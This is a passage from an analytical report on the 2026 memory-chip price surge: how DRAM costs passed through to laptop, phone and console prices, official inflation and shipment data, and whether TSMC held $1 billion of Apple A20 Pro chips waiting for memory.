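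Some published percentages are hard to reconcile. In October, Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) reported DRAM price increases of about 80%, 40% and 20% for the last three quarters of 2026, attributing them to TrendForce, which was citing press reports. Together these increases would triple the price, but TrendForce's own forecasts for the same quarters would only double it. Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), relaying a *Nikkei* report, said the DRAM price was more than double its level at the end of 2025, after ten months of record highs. The Edaily story from the day before reported eight monthly increases for PC DRAM. The two stories probably track different prices, and neither can be compared directly with the fourfold increase above, which covers all conventional DRAM and compares whole quarters.

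It also matters whether a percentage is quarterly or yearly. An increase of 15% every quarter comes to 75% over a year.

### The steps from chip to shop

Device makers start paying higher memory prices when their contracts reset, usually once a quarter. HP's chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, said the company's memory costs roughly doubled from the previous quarter in the quarter that began on 1 February 2026, according to CRN's *HP CFO*. The third-quarter reset came late, as the spring one had. Talks over PC memory reached a stalemate in July, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026), and slipped into August, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026).

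The maker then uses up memory it bought earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, buyers of phone DRAM held an average of 12 to 14 weeks' supply, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. If a company uses its oldest chips first, a price increase doesn't affect the cost of its phones until about three months later.

The increase adds more to a device's cost when memory makes up a larger share of the bill of materials, the total cost of the parts. Late in 2025, HP put the share of memory and storage in its PCs at 15% to 18%. In February 2026, HP's Parkhill estimated it at about 35% for the year, according to PC Gamer's *HP warns that memory now makes up around 35% of the cost*. Both figures include the storage drive as well as DRAM, though some headlines mention only memory.

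HP's estimate of 35% assumed a larger price increase than the doubling it had just reported. If nothing else in the PC changes, a doubling raises the share of memory and storage from 15–18% to 26–31%. For the share to reach 35%, they have to cost 2.5 to 3.1 times as much as before. Parkhill expected further increases later in the year, and TrendForce's figures for the following quarters suggest she was right.

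After that, the maker and the retailer each decide how much of the increase to add to their price. Makers can't absorb much of it. HP's operating margin, the share of sales left as profit after running costs, was 6.9% in the quarter to January 2026, according to Futurum's *HP Q1 FY 2026 Earnings*. That figure covers printers as well as PCs and is from before HP's memory costs doubled.

### A laptop for $750

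A laptop that sells for $750 before tax might have parts that cost the maker $540, including $90 for memory and storage. The maker sells it to a retailer for $675, leaving $135, or 20% of that price, for assembly, shipping, repairs, advertising and profit. The retailer adds $75, which is 10% of the shop price. The $90 is about 17% of the parts cost, within HP's range for 2025. The other amounts are assumptions.

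If the cost of memory and storage rises by 100%, as HP's did in early 2026:

Added cost = memory cost before × percentage rise = $90 × 100% = $90

The parts now cost $630. If the maker and the retailer each add the extra $90 to their old prices, the maker charges $765 and the retailer charges $840, up 12%. Both earn as many dollars per laptop as before.

If they protect their percentage margins instead, the maker needs a price of which $630 is 80%, and the retailer needs a price of which the maker's price is 90%:

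- Maker's price: $630 ÷ 0.8 = $787.50
- Shop price: $787.50 ÷ 0.9 = $875

The laptop is now 17% more expensive. Each extra dollar of memory cost has added $1.39 to the shop price, of which the memory maker receives $1.

The next table adds a case in which memory and storage rise to 35% of the parts cost, HP's estimate for 2026. If the other parts still cost $450, memory and storage would cost $242, an increase of 169%.

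| Case | Memory and storage | Share of parts cost | Shop price, cost passed on in dollars | Shop price, percentage margins kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $90 | 17% | $750 | $750 |
| Cost doubles | $180 | 29% | $840 | $875 |
| HP's 35% share | $242 | 35% | $902 | $962 |

A maker that kept the old price after the doubling would earn $90 less per laptop. At HP's operating margin of 6.9%, the maker's profit on a $675 laptop was previously about $47, so it would now be selling at a loss.

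If a laptop maker raises its price only by the added memory cost, it still earns $135 per laptop, but its profit margin, which investors watch, falls to 17.6% of the new $765 price. Raising the price enough to keep the same margin increases the profit on each laptop but puts off more buyers. HP seems to have expected to recover less than the full cost in the short run. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Parkhill said in February that the year's earnings would probably be closer to the low end of the company's forecast because of memory prices.

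By the end of 2026, the increase could be much larger than in the table. If the maker paid TrendForce's average contract prices and changed nothing in the laptop, memory and storage would cost 3.4 to 4 times as much as a year earlier. That would add $215 to $270 to the maker's costs. The shop price would be $965 to $1,020 if companies passed on only the added cost, or roughly $1,050 to $1,125 if they kept their percentage margins. These prices exclude sales tax, and a 20% value-added tax would make each increase a fifth larger.

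Few makers would leave a laptop's specifications unchanged. Evertiq reported in October that PC brands were fitting smaller drives in mainstream models to save money. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that some were also considering an older type of graphics memory. If a $750 laptop goes up to $800 but has half the storage, the effective price increase is more than $50.

### Cheap devices

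A gigabyte of a given type of memory costs about the same in a cheap laptop as in an expensive one. Suppose a $450 laptop and a $1,500 laptop have the same memory and storage, and the cost of those parts rises by $90. If both prices go up by $90, the cheap laptop's price rises by 20% and the expensive one's by 6%. Cheap laptops usually have less memory, but rarely in proportion to their price. If the $450 laptop had half as much memory and storage, the increase would be $45, which is still 10% of its price.

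Memory is a smaller share of the parts cost of an expensive device because the screen, processor and case cost more. The maker also tends to earn more profit per device, so it can absorb more of an increase in memory prices. Phone makers can save money by fitting less memory, but this works better in high-end phones, which remain usable with 4 gigabytes less, than in entry-level phones, which have little memory to remove. In 2026, TrendForce expected 12 gigabytes to become the usual amount in high-end phones and 8 gigabytes to return as the standard in mid-range phones, while many entry-level phones stayed at 4.

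LPDDR4X, the older type of memory that many cheap phones use, rose in price by 70% to 75% in the second quarter of 2026. That was slightly less than the rise for LPDDR5X, so a larger price increase isn't why the shortage hurts cheap phones.

### Why shop prices lag

The delays add up. Suppose a maker holds 13 weeks of memory, in line with TrendForce's figure for phone DRAM. If assembly and testing take three weeks, shipping by sea takes four and the device waits in a warehouse or shop for another four, then:

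13 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 24 weeks

A contract price that rises at the start of January would then reach shop prices in the middle of June. Only the 13-week figure in this estimate comes from a source, and the delay differs from company to company. A maker can raise its prices earlier because it knows it will pay more to replace the chips it uses. The increase comes later if the maker has promised a business customer a fixed price for the year.

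Events in 2026 fit a delay of several months. Memory prices began to climb steeply in October 2025, but HP didn't feel the jump in costs until February. At the end of June, TrendForce's *3Q26 Memory Price Forecast* (2026) reported that rising costs were forcing brands to raise retail prices, and in July TrendForce linked higher shop prices to a sharp drop in notebook shipments. Even in October, the increases of the first half of the year hadn't fully reached shop prices. 蘇 relayed TrendForce's forecast that notebook stocks would shift to machines with high-cost parts in the fourth quarter, hurting sales. Phone makers had by then used up their cheap memory.

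The same delay would apply if memory became cheaper, because makers would first have to use up their expensive stock. In late 2026, PC makers were still buying as much DRAM as they could because they expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

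## Which devices became dearer, and did people buy fewer?

Laptops, phones, game consoles and memory sold separately became more expensive in 2026, and in the third quarter manufacturers shipped about a fifth fewer PCs and phones than a year earlier. The press called the shortage "RAMageddon", after RAM, or working memory. Gangwar (2026) used the word on 30 July in *Planning to buy a new phone?* and wrote that prices had risen for products from smartphones to gaming handhelds.

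### Announced increases, estimates and forecasts

On 25 June 2026 Microsoft announced that the Xbox Series X would go from $650 to $800 and the Series S from $400 to $500, according to *当AI成为通胀发动机*, a Chinese commentary on AI and inflation by 研外之意. Apple raised Mac and iPad prices the same day. The Xbox increase was Microsoft's third in 13 months. The first came before the shortage set in, so memory can't explain all of the rise in Xbox prices over that period.

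Memory sold separately rose most in price. In June, The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US* (2026) reported that memory had gone from $100 to $300 in six months, and that customers might be better off buying a new computer. A memory module consists almost entirely of memory chips, so its price closely follows theirs, whereas memory and storage made up only about a sixth of a PC's parts cost before the shortage.

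The evidence for laptops is mostly less specific. 研外之意 reported that Apple's entry-level MacBook Neo went from $599 to $699, but said only that Asus, Dell and HP were either raising prices or dropping low-end and mid-range models. The article also cited a Counterpoint estimate that PC makers had raised prices by more than 20%. 杨 wrote in *AI加剧美国通胀？* in July that companies including Dell had recently announced price increases of up to 25%.

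Two claims, one about Samsung and one about Nvidia, have weak support. On 1 August, 中财网's *三星警告内存短缺将持续恶化至2028年* (2026) reported that Samsung had raised Galaxy phone and tablet prices and that demand had fallen as a result, but it gave no models or amounts. An increase is plausible, since Samsung's phone business had just made its first quarterly loss, which the company blamed on component costs. The article also reported that Nvidia was expected to raise the prices of its consumer graphics cards by 20% to 30%, without saying who expected it. A $500 card would then cost $600 to $650.

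Counterpoint forecast that prices of other Android phones would rise by about $30 for cheap models and $150 to $200 for the most expensive ones, according to 研外之意.

| Product | Old price | New price or increase | Date | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox Series X | $650 | $800 (+23%) | 25 June 2026 | Announced | 研外之意 |
| Xbox Series S | $400 | $500 (+25%) | 25 June 2026 | Announced | 研外之意 |
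| Memory sold separately | $100 | $300 (+200%) | Six months to June 2026 | Shop price | The Business Times |
| PCs | – | over 20% | By June 2026 | Counterpoint estimate | 研外之意 |
| Cheap phones | – | about $30 | 2026 | Counterpoint forecast | 研外之意 |
| Top-end phones | – | $150–200 | 2026 | Counterpoint forecast | 研外之意 |
| Galaxy phones and tablets | – | no amount given | By 1 August 2026 | Press report | 中财网 |
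| Nvidia consumer graphics cards | – | 20–30% | Expected on 1 August 2026 | Unattributed forecast | 中财网 |

In percentage terms, the forecast price rises are not much larger for cheap phones than for expensive ones, because expensive phones have much more memory. An extra $30 adds at least 15% to a phone that sells for under $200, and $150 to $200 adds 15% to 20% to a $1,000 phone. Counterpoint's example of a cheap phone had 6 gigabytes of DRAM and 128 of storage, while its flagship had 16 and 512. Memory and storage made up 43% of the cheap phone's parts cost in the first quarter, and Counterpoint expected them to reach 41% in the flagship in the second. The makers of cheap phones are still worse off because they earn much less on each phone and their customers have less money to spare.

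### Less memory, fewer cheap models

Some makers changed their products instead of raising prices. By late June, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were putting less DRAM into mid-range phones, dropping models and postponing launches, according to 研外之意, who didn't name the phones. The research firm Omdia also found that manufacturers were shipping fewer low-margin devices because memory costs left them little room to adjust prices, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*.

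In an example from 研外之意, a phone with 6 gigabytes of DRAM and 128 of storage costs $180 to make until rising memory prices push the cost to $225. To keep selling it for $199, the maker cuts it to 4 gigabytes of DRAM and 64 of storage. According to the article, US statistics would record no inflation in this case.

That is probably wrong. The article explains that US statisticians treat two additional gigabytes in a phone as more product for the money, and the same method should treat two fewer gigabytes as a price increase. Frischholz reports in *Festplatten 41 Prozent teurer* that Germany's statistics office adjusts for such changes. Suppose a new €700 laptop replaces a €700 model that had more storage, and statisticians value the missing storage at €50. The old laptop would have been worth €650 without that storage, so they record a price increase of nearly 8%.

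The effect of a discontinued model is harder to capture in price statistics. If a shop used to sell a phone for $120 and its cheapest one now costs $170, someone with $120 to spend can't buy a new phone there. An index that adjusts for quality may attribute much of the $50 difference to the newer phone being better, which is correct as a measure of prices but doesn't reflect that this customer can no longer afford one.

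### What official statistics show

Germany has the most detailed recent figures. Frischholz reported them on 24 November.

| Product | Price change, 2020 to 2025 | Price change, October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | −9.3% | +14.9% |
| Desktop PCs | −16.3% | +13.1% |
| Game consoles | −4.2% | +13.0% |
| Phones without a contract | −11.7% | +12.2% |
| Smartwatches and other wearables | −3.3% | +6.1% |
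| Hard drives | – | +40.8% |
| Storage media and USB sticks | – | +22.1% |
| Televisions | – | −9.2% |
| All consumer goods and services | – | +2.8% |

One year of higher prices reversed most of the price falls of the previous five. Combining the two columns gives a rough, quality-adjusted comparison with 2020. Laptops now cost about 4% more, consoles 8% more and phones about the same, while desktops are still 5% cheaper. Televisions, cameras and audio equipment became cheaper over the past year, so electronics prices as a whole did not simply rise with general inflation.

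The 14.9% increase for laptops is close to the 12% to 17% calculated in the worked example of a $750 laptop whose memory and storage costs doubled. By late 2026 contract prices had far more than doubled, and passing on the full increase would have made the same laptop at least 29% more expensive. Part of the difference is probably because shop prices lag behind contract prices, and makers may also have accepted lower profits. If contract prices stay where they are, German laptop prices could rise further in 2027.

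In India, prices of information and communication equipment were 7.75% higher in October than a year earlier, up from 4.94% in September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Driven Chip Shortage Pushes Up Consumer Electronics Prices in India* (2026). The finance ministry attributed rising electronics prices to the chip shortage.

The United States has no year-on-year comparison for most products in October because of a gap in data collection in 2025, as EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026) explained. In the three months to October, computer and peripheral prices rose at an annualized rate of 25%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). That is about 5.7% in three months. Smartphone prices also rose by a record amount in the October data. In May, the US index for software and computer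 accessories, which is closely tied to memory prices, was already up a record 14.5% from a year earlier.

### How much this adds to inflation

These increases are large for a buyer but small in the overall cost of living, because households spend little of their budget on devices. US consumer prices rose by 3.7% in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). Phones, computers, televisions and video equipment together make up 0.87% of the basket of goods and services behind that index. 研外之意 assumed that their prices would rise by 15% in 2026 and that memory would cause 65% of the increase:

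0.87% × 15% × 65% = 0.085 percentage points

Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis arrived at a much higher number in August. Mehrotra (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, used a different index, core PCE, which covers consumer spending without food and energy. Video and information processing equipment makes up 2.4% of it, and the category's prices rose by 12.2% in the year to July. Between 2015 and 2019, they had fallen by 6.5% a year. The effect depends on whether the comparison is with stable prices or with the usual decline:

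- Compared with stable prices: 2.4% × 12.2% = 0.29 percentage points
- Compared with the usual decline: 2.4% × (12.2% + 6.5%) = 0.45 percentage points

Mehrotra uses the second comparison and estimates the effect at 0.4 percentage points, about an eighth of the 3.3% core inflation rate. This comparison is better for judging the effect of AI demand because cheaper electronics used to offset price increases elsewhere, but it assumes that prices would have kept falling as quickly as before the pandemic. US tariffs are an unlikely explanation for the increase, since the category is largely exempt from them.

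Similarly, Goldman Sachs economist Megan Peters expected in July that the index for software and accessories would peak in November at about 30% above its level a year earlier, adding 0.36 points to core PCE inflation, 杨 reported. Including more expensive software and electricity, AI would add 0.5 points by the end of the year. Peters put the peak effect of memory in other rich economies at only 0.01 to 0.09 points, because the affected products have a much smaller weight in those countries' indexes.

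In Germany, laptop prices rose about five times as fast as prices overall, but the head of the statistics office named energy as the main reason for the 2.8% inflation rate in October, according to Destatis' *KORREKTUR* (2026).

People may notice the increases more than their small weight suggests. Eric Johnson of Columbia Business School says in CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* that consumers track phone prices and that "phones are the new milk", a product they use to judge the cost of living.

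### PC shipments

Sales fell most sharply in the third quarter. PC makers shipped 62.7 million machines, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier, after a 3.8% decline in the second quarter, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026) noted that this was the worst third-quarter decline IDC has recorded.

Other estimates of the decline in PC shipments are at least as large. IANS's *Global PC shipments declines 22.4 pc to 55.4 million units in Q3* (2026) reported a 22.4% decline. The research firm Gartner put it at nearly a quarter, according to Kobie (2026), in *Gartner*, which may be the same estimate. The firms' totals differ by several million machines, probably because they don't count the same types of PC.

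Shipments are deliveries from manufacturers, mostly to distributors and shops, so they can rise or fall well before customers change what they buy. Early in 2026, manufacturers and shops stocked up on PCs before memory costs pushed prices higher. In the third quarter they were still selling those machines and ordered fewer new ones. Shipments usually rise from the second quarter to the third, but this time they fell 9.1%.

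The two quarters together give a better idea of demand. IDC's percentages imply that PC shipments fell 12%, from about 150 million in the second and third quarters of 2025 to 132 million in the same quarters of 2026. This may still overstate the drop in demand, because some of the stockpiling took place in the first quarter.

Forecasts for 2026 worsened as the year went on. In late 2025, IDC warned that the PC market could shrink by up to 9%. By the end of June, 研外之意 was citing a forecast of an 11.3% decline, without naming the forecaster. Shipments did not fall in the first quarter, so they would have to fall by about a fifth in the fourth for that forecast to come true. IDC thought in October that a weaker economy could make the outlook even worse.

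Lenovo, Dell and HP each shipped over 20% fewer PCs in the third quarter than a year earlier. Together they shipped 11.6 million fewer, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. That is nearly three quarters of the decline IDC measured across the whole market. Their combined market share is well below three quarters, so they lost share to smaller competitors.

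### Phone shipments

Phone shipments fell by 20% to 22% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) counted 255.3 million phones and called the decline the largest of any quarter so far. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* reported Omdia's count of 254.7 million, a 20% decline. The firms differ mainly on the third quarter of 2025, for which their percentages imply shipments of 327 million by IDC's count and 318 million by Omdia's.

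Counterpoint also estimated that smartphone shipments fell 20%, to their lowest third-quarter level since 2012 (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*). The drop was close to what the firm had expected. At the end of June, 研外之意 cited a forecast of a 12.9% decline for the whole of 2026, with sales of phones under $200 falling by 20%.

Smartphone shipments in China fell by 15.4% to 57.9 million, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). IDC's two reports together imply a steeper decline of about 24% outside China. Omdia found that higher prices were hurting demand especially in emerging markets, where many buyers choose cheap phones.

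Samsung and Apple gained share, while the large Chinese brands that rely on cheaper phones lost it. Omdia's estimates for the third quarter show how far apart they were:

| Maker | Change in shipments from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Apple | about 0% |
| Samsung | −5% |
| Xiaomi | −29% |
| OPPO | −39% |
| Whole market | −20% |

Samsung and Apple together had 45% of shipments, up from about 37% a year earlier, based on Omdia's percentages. A company's share rises by a quarter if its shipments stay the same while the market shrinks by 20%. Samsung's shipments fell only slightly, despite the reported drop in demand for Galaxy phones. Its cheap and mid-range Galaxy A phones helped it compete with other Android makers, so selling expensive phones is not the only way to limit a fall in shipments.

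Huawei is the main exception among Chinese brands. Its shipments in China rose by 17.3% while the market there shrank.

### Did people buy fewer devices?

People very probably bought fewer devices, but the shipment figures don't show how many fewer. IDC's Francisco Jeronimo said that many phone buyers were keeping their current devices longer as higher prices reached the shops. Omdia found that distributors and retailers were also cautious about restocking before the holidays, because each phone tied up more of their money. Part of the 20% decline in shipments therefore came from sellers holding less stock.

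Shortages of parts also reduced shipments. Counterpoint said a lack of components had disrupted phone deliveries, and IDC named supply problems as one reason for the decline in PC shipments. Phone shipments fall when people don't want to buy, when makers can't get enough memory, and when makers decide not to build phones that would lose money. All three happened in the third quarter, and none of the research firms published a breakdown of their effects.

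By October, PC sellers feared that weak demand would leave them with too much stock, according to IDC's Jitesh Ubrani. He said this could lead to promotions and some short-term relief for buyers, though prices would still be well above those of a year before. Some phone makers had meanwhile raised their production plans because they expected parts to become scarcer in 2027. IDC advised people who couldn't put off buying a phone to use the holiday offers instead of waiting for lower prices. It expected no recovery in the phone market before 2028.

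## Was $1 billion of Apple's A20 Pro chips waiting for memory?

Some A20 Pro processors were probably waiting for memory in early August 2026, but the evidence that they were worth $1 billion is weak. Tim Culpan had sources for the wait, but he estimated the amount himself. His estimate equals a rise in TSMC's inventories across all its customers. Ming-Chi Kuo agreed that Apple was short of memory but said no such stock of processors had built up.

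The A20 Pro is the processor in the iPhone 18 Pro and in Apple's first foldable phone, which the press called the iPhone Ultra in August and Apple later named the iPhone Duo. It is the first Apple chip made on N2, TSMC's 2-nanometer process.

### What Culpan's sources said

Culpan, a journalist in Taipei, published the story in his newsletter, Culpium, on 5 August. The free part of *Apple is Scrambling for DRAM Weeks Ahead of Ultra, iPhone 18 Launch* cited unnamed sources who said Apple and its assemblers were working to rush deliveries of mobile DRAM. The new phones' expected debut was less than six weeks away. Subscribers got more detail, including a passage on TSMC's inventories.

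The fullest retelling is TechSpot's *Apple A20 Pro production going smoothly except DRAM*. Culpan's sources said that TSMC was making A20 Pro wafers in good volumes and with good yields (a high share of the chips worked). The wafers were stacking up because the DRAM for the next step hadn't arrived. TechSpot doesn't attribute its figure of around $1 billion to a source, but MacRumors calls it Culpan's estimate.

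To support the estimate, Culpan cited TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang. On 16 July Huang told investors that days of inventory (a company's stock divided by its average daily cost of goods sold) had risen by seven to 87, "primarily due to the ramp of N2 technology", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Huang was talking about the whole company, and Culpan inferred the link to Apple and to missing memory.

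Culpan wrote that Apple and its assemblers "remain confident that they can meet initial demand", Tom's Hardware reported. His sources worried more that online orders would take longer afterwards and shops would run out quickly. Foxconn and BYD, which assemble the main circuit boards and the phones in China, would also have less time to build up stock if the processors reached them late.

Some outlets made the claim stronger when they repeated it. TweakTown wrote that TSMC was holding "over $1 billion" of finished chips, but Culpan had described wafers that still had to be packaged.

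### Why a processor needs its memory before it leaves TSMC

A processor cut from a wafer is a bare piece of silicon. Packaging adds the wiring that connects it to the rest of the phone and, in an iPhone, also joins it to its DRAM. Without that memory, TSMC can't complete the unit that Foxconn or BYD solders to the circuit board.

For about a decade, TSMC packaged Apple's phone processors using InFO-PoP (integrated fan-out, package on package). TSMC sets the processor in resin and adds thin layers of wiring that spread its connections over a larger area. The DRAM, in its own package, goes on top. This saves space on the board but puts the memory over the hottest chip in the phone.

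In the newer method, WMCM (wafer-level multi-chip module), the processor and memory sit side by side on shared wiring. TSMC joins them for a whole wafer of units at once, then cuts the units apart. Culpan has described it as roughly "CoWoS for mobile"; CoWoS is the packaging that puts HBM next to an AI processor. TrendForce expected the change to shorten signal paths and reduce heat buildup during heavy use.

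Missing memory causes more trouble with WMCM than with package-on-package designs, where the DRAM is a separate part and a manufacturer can in principle finish the lower half and add the memory later. With WMCM, TSMC needs the memory when it assembles the wafer, so it can't finish the units without it. TSMC can still store processed wafers before packaging, and Culpan's sources said that it was doing so. TechRadar's *TSMC reportedly has $1 billion of Apple chips awaiting delivery of DRAM* therefore goes too far in concluding that WMCM keeps the processors from being stockpiled.

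Journalists disagree about which packaging method the waiting chips needed. TechSpot, Tom's Hardware and TechRadar say WMCM, while TweakTown says InFO-PoP and adds that packaging takes two weeks. The disagreement may come from confusing two chips. Saleem, in *Apple A20 Chip Likely To Miss Out On New WMCM Packaging Tech*, relayed a rumor that the plain A20, for the cheaper iPhone 18, would keep the older packaging because of the DRAM shortage. TrendForce, which did its own research on the autumn models, expected all three to have the A20 Pro and to move to WMCM. WMCM is therefore better supported for the A20 Pro. With either method, the processor couldn't go into a phone without DRAM.

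A queue may also have formed because WMCM was new. In August TSMC was still testing it on pilot lines in Longtan, and the Chiayi factory that would do most of the work was not fully running, according to TechSpot. Wafers can pile up at a packaging line that is just starting, even when there is plenty of memory. Culpan's sources blamed only DRAM, though.

### Kuo's rebuttal

Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who follows Apple's suppliers, replied on X on 10 August. He said his industry checks suggested that Apple had cut its hardware shipment plans for the year because of the memory shortage. But Apple plans its processor production at least three months ahead, based on the memory it expects to have, according to a passage quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Ming-Chi Kuo Refutes Claims of Massive Apple Chip Bottleneck* (2026). TSMC sometimes builds unfinished stock in advance, but Kuo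 saw no benefit in that when the bottleneck was elsewhere, because Apple would be paying TSMC to make and hold chips that nobody could finish.

He accepted that "tight memory supply is real", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Cutting Back 2026 Hardware Shipments Due to Memory Shortage* (2026). But he rejected the idea that TSMC had built up $1 billion of unfinished processors and then had to wait for memory. He thought this would be unusual for two companies that coordinate their supply chains so closely.

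Planning three months ahead only prevents a pile-up if the memory arrives as expected. Apple would have had to set TSMC's output by early May for wafers due for packaging in early August. By then, some memory makers had offered only tentative prices for phone DRAM in the second quarter, let alone the third. If Apple no longer had memory contracts of a year or longer, as Saleem had reported, its plan for August depended on a guess about supply. The cut in shipment plans could also have left processors without memory if Apple made it after TSMC had started the wafers.

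Apple may also have had a reason to keep taking wafers. Culpan reported earlier in the year that customers had booked N2 capacity through the end of 2027. A company that gives up its place on a sold-out production line may not get it back, so holding unfinished chips for a few weeks could be cheaper than losing that place. Nobody has reported that Apple reasoned this way, but the possibility weakens Kuo's argument that the company had nothing to gain.

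Kuo also gave three reasons not to attribute TSMC's higher inventory to Apple, which iTiger's *Ming-Chi Kuo Dismisses Claims of Apple Chip Stockpile* lists:

- Inventory days usually rise when TSMC starts production on a new node.
- TSMC's inventory includes finished goods, raw materials, supplies and spare parts as well as unfinished chips.
- Apple isn't the only 2-nanometer customer. AMD and MediaTek use the process too, and tbreak adds Qualcomm.

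These points can be compared with TSMC's accounts.

### What was in TSMC's inventory

TSMC's earlier results support the first point. In the third quarter of 2020, days of inventory rose by three days, to 58, mainly because TSMC was starting up its 5-nanometer process, according to TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020). The rise in the second quarter of 2026 was more than twice as large, so the 2020 precedent doesn't rule out an additional cause.

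The timing fits Kuo's account better. Inventory days had already risen by six, to 80, in the first quarter of 2026. Huang attributed that to the start of 2-nanometer production and strong demand for 3-nanometer chips, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Nearly half of the 13-day rise since the end of 2025 therefore came by March, too early to have much to do with memory for phones due in September.

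Kuo's second point is correct but turns out to matter little. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) breaks the inventory down by type, in billions of New Taiwan dollars:

| Type of inventory | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in process | 188.0 | 283.9 | +95.9 |
| Finished goods | 29.4 | 35.3 | +5.9 |
| Raw materials | 45.9 | 40.0 | −5.9 |
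| Supplies and spare parts | 24.8 | 26.3 | +1.5 |
| Total | 288.1 | 385.5 | +97.4 |

Almost all of the increase was in work in process, meaning chips that TSMC had started but not finished, as we would expect if Culpan's account is right. TSMC's board approved these statements on 11 August, after both men had published.

TSMC's work in process rose by about $3.0 billion in six months. Apple had reportedly reserved around half of TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity, according to Wccftech's *Apple’s A20 Chip To See An 80 Percent Cost Hike To $280*. If a third of the increase belonged to Apple, that would be $1 billion, so it is easy to believe that TSMC's factories held that much in unfinished Apple chips.

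But work in process includes every wafer from its first processing step onward, and a wafer spends months in the factory. Many of the wafers for phones going on sale in September would have been partway through production on 30 June even without a memory shortage. The accounts don't show how many had finished processing and were waiting for DRAM, and they only cover the position up to 30 June, five weeks before Culpan's report.

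MacroMicro's *N2 Arrives Capex Climbs TSMC Doubles Down on AI Investment*, an analysis of the same results, attributed the buildup to preparations for mass-producing 2-nanometer chips in the second half of the year. This is close to Huang's explanation and would explain the buildup even if no chips were waiting for memory.

### Where the $1 billion may have come from

Multiplying the extra inventory days by TSMC's daily costs gives almost exactly Culpan's figure. The company's cost of revenue in the second quarter was $12,977 million, according to TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026), and the quarter had 91 days:

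- Daily cost: $12,977 million ÷ 91 = $142.6 million
- Seven extra days: 7 × $142.6 million = $998 million

The match suggests that Culpan may have calculated his number this way, though he could have heard it from a source. If he did calculate it, he assumed that 80 days of inventory was normal, that all the extra stock belonged to Apple and that all of it was waiting for memory. The 80-day baseline is arbitrary. Using the figure from a year earlier, 76 days, gives 11 extra days and $1.6 billion. If only half of the seven days' worth belonged to Apple, in line with its reported share of 2-nanometer capacity, Apple's part would be $500 million. The assumption that all of it was waiting for memory conflicts with what work in process normally contains.

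Inventory days are a rough measure. MacroMicro put the figure for the same quarter at 76.5 days instead of 87. Using the average of the opening and closing stock and a 90-day quarter gives the lower figure. TSMC's inventory also grew by $2.3 billion during the quarter, more than twice the value of seven days' costs.

### How many processors is $1 billion?

Another way to test the figure is to turn it into chips. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so this requires assumptions. Suppose Apple pays $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer and an A20 Pro measures 100 square millimeters. About 640 of them fit on a wafer, and if 78% work, TSMC gets 500 good ones:

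- $1 billion ÷ $30,000 = 33,300 wafers
- 33,300 wafers × 500 chips = 16.7 million processors

Each processor then costs Apple $60 before packaging. Wccftech reported a much higher cost of $280 per A20 chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy only 3.6 million chips. But with 500 chips per wafer, $280 per chip implies a wafer price of $140,000, so Wccftech's figure either includes a lot besides the silicon or is too high.

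It also matters whether $1 billion is the price Apple pays or what the chips cost TSMC to make. Companies record inventory at cost. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter, so on average its chips cost it about a third of what customers pay. The 2-nanometer chips were less profitable, and TSMC expected them to lower its overall gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year.

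Apple's production plans give a scale for judging these results. According to Culpan, assemblers had heard that Apple would build about 200 million phones of this generation over its lifetime. Less than 10% would be the foldable, with the rest split evenly between Pro and standard models. That makes 100 to 110 million phones with an A20 Pro, counting the foldable, or about two million a week if Apple spread production evenly over a year.

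| How the $1 billion is valued | Value per chip | Number of chips | Weeks of average production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported A20 cost | $280 | 3.6 million | 2 |
| Assumed wafer price | $60 | 16.7 million | 8 |
| TSMC's cost, if half the price | $30 | 33 million | 17 |
| TSMC's cost at its average margin | $19 | 52 million | 26 |

At the assumed price, a $1 billion backlog would be large but possible. Apple builds phones faster than average before a launch, and it needs millions of them on the first day. In the second quarter, 2-nanometer chips brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, or at most $1.2 billion from all customers. Production was rising steeply, but a $1 billion backlog in early August would still have been nearly as large as TSMC's 2-nanometer sales for that entire quarter.

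Part of that stock would have been there without any shortage. If packaging takes two weeks, as TweakTown reported, about four million processors, worth $240 million at $60 each, are being packaged at any time.

The last row of the table is hard to believe, because it would mean that TSMC had already made about half of this generation's A20 Pro chips and that all of them were waiting for memory five weeks before the launch. So if Culpan derived his figure from inventory days, which measure stock at cost, most of the $1 billion was probably something other than A20 Pros waiting for memory, unless the first 2-nanometer wafers cost TSMC nearly as much as it charged for them.

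### Too few processors or too many?

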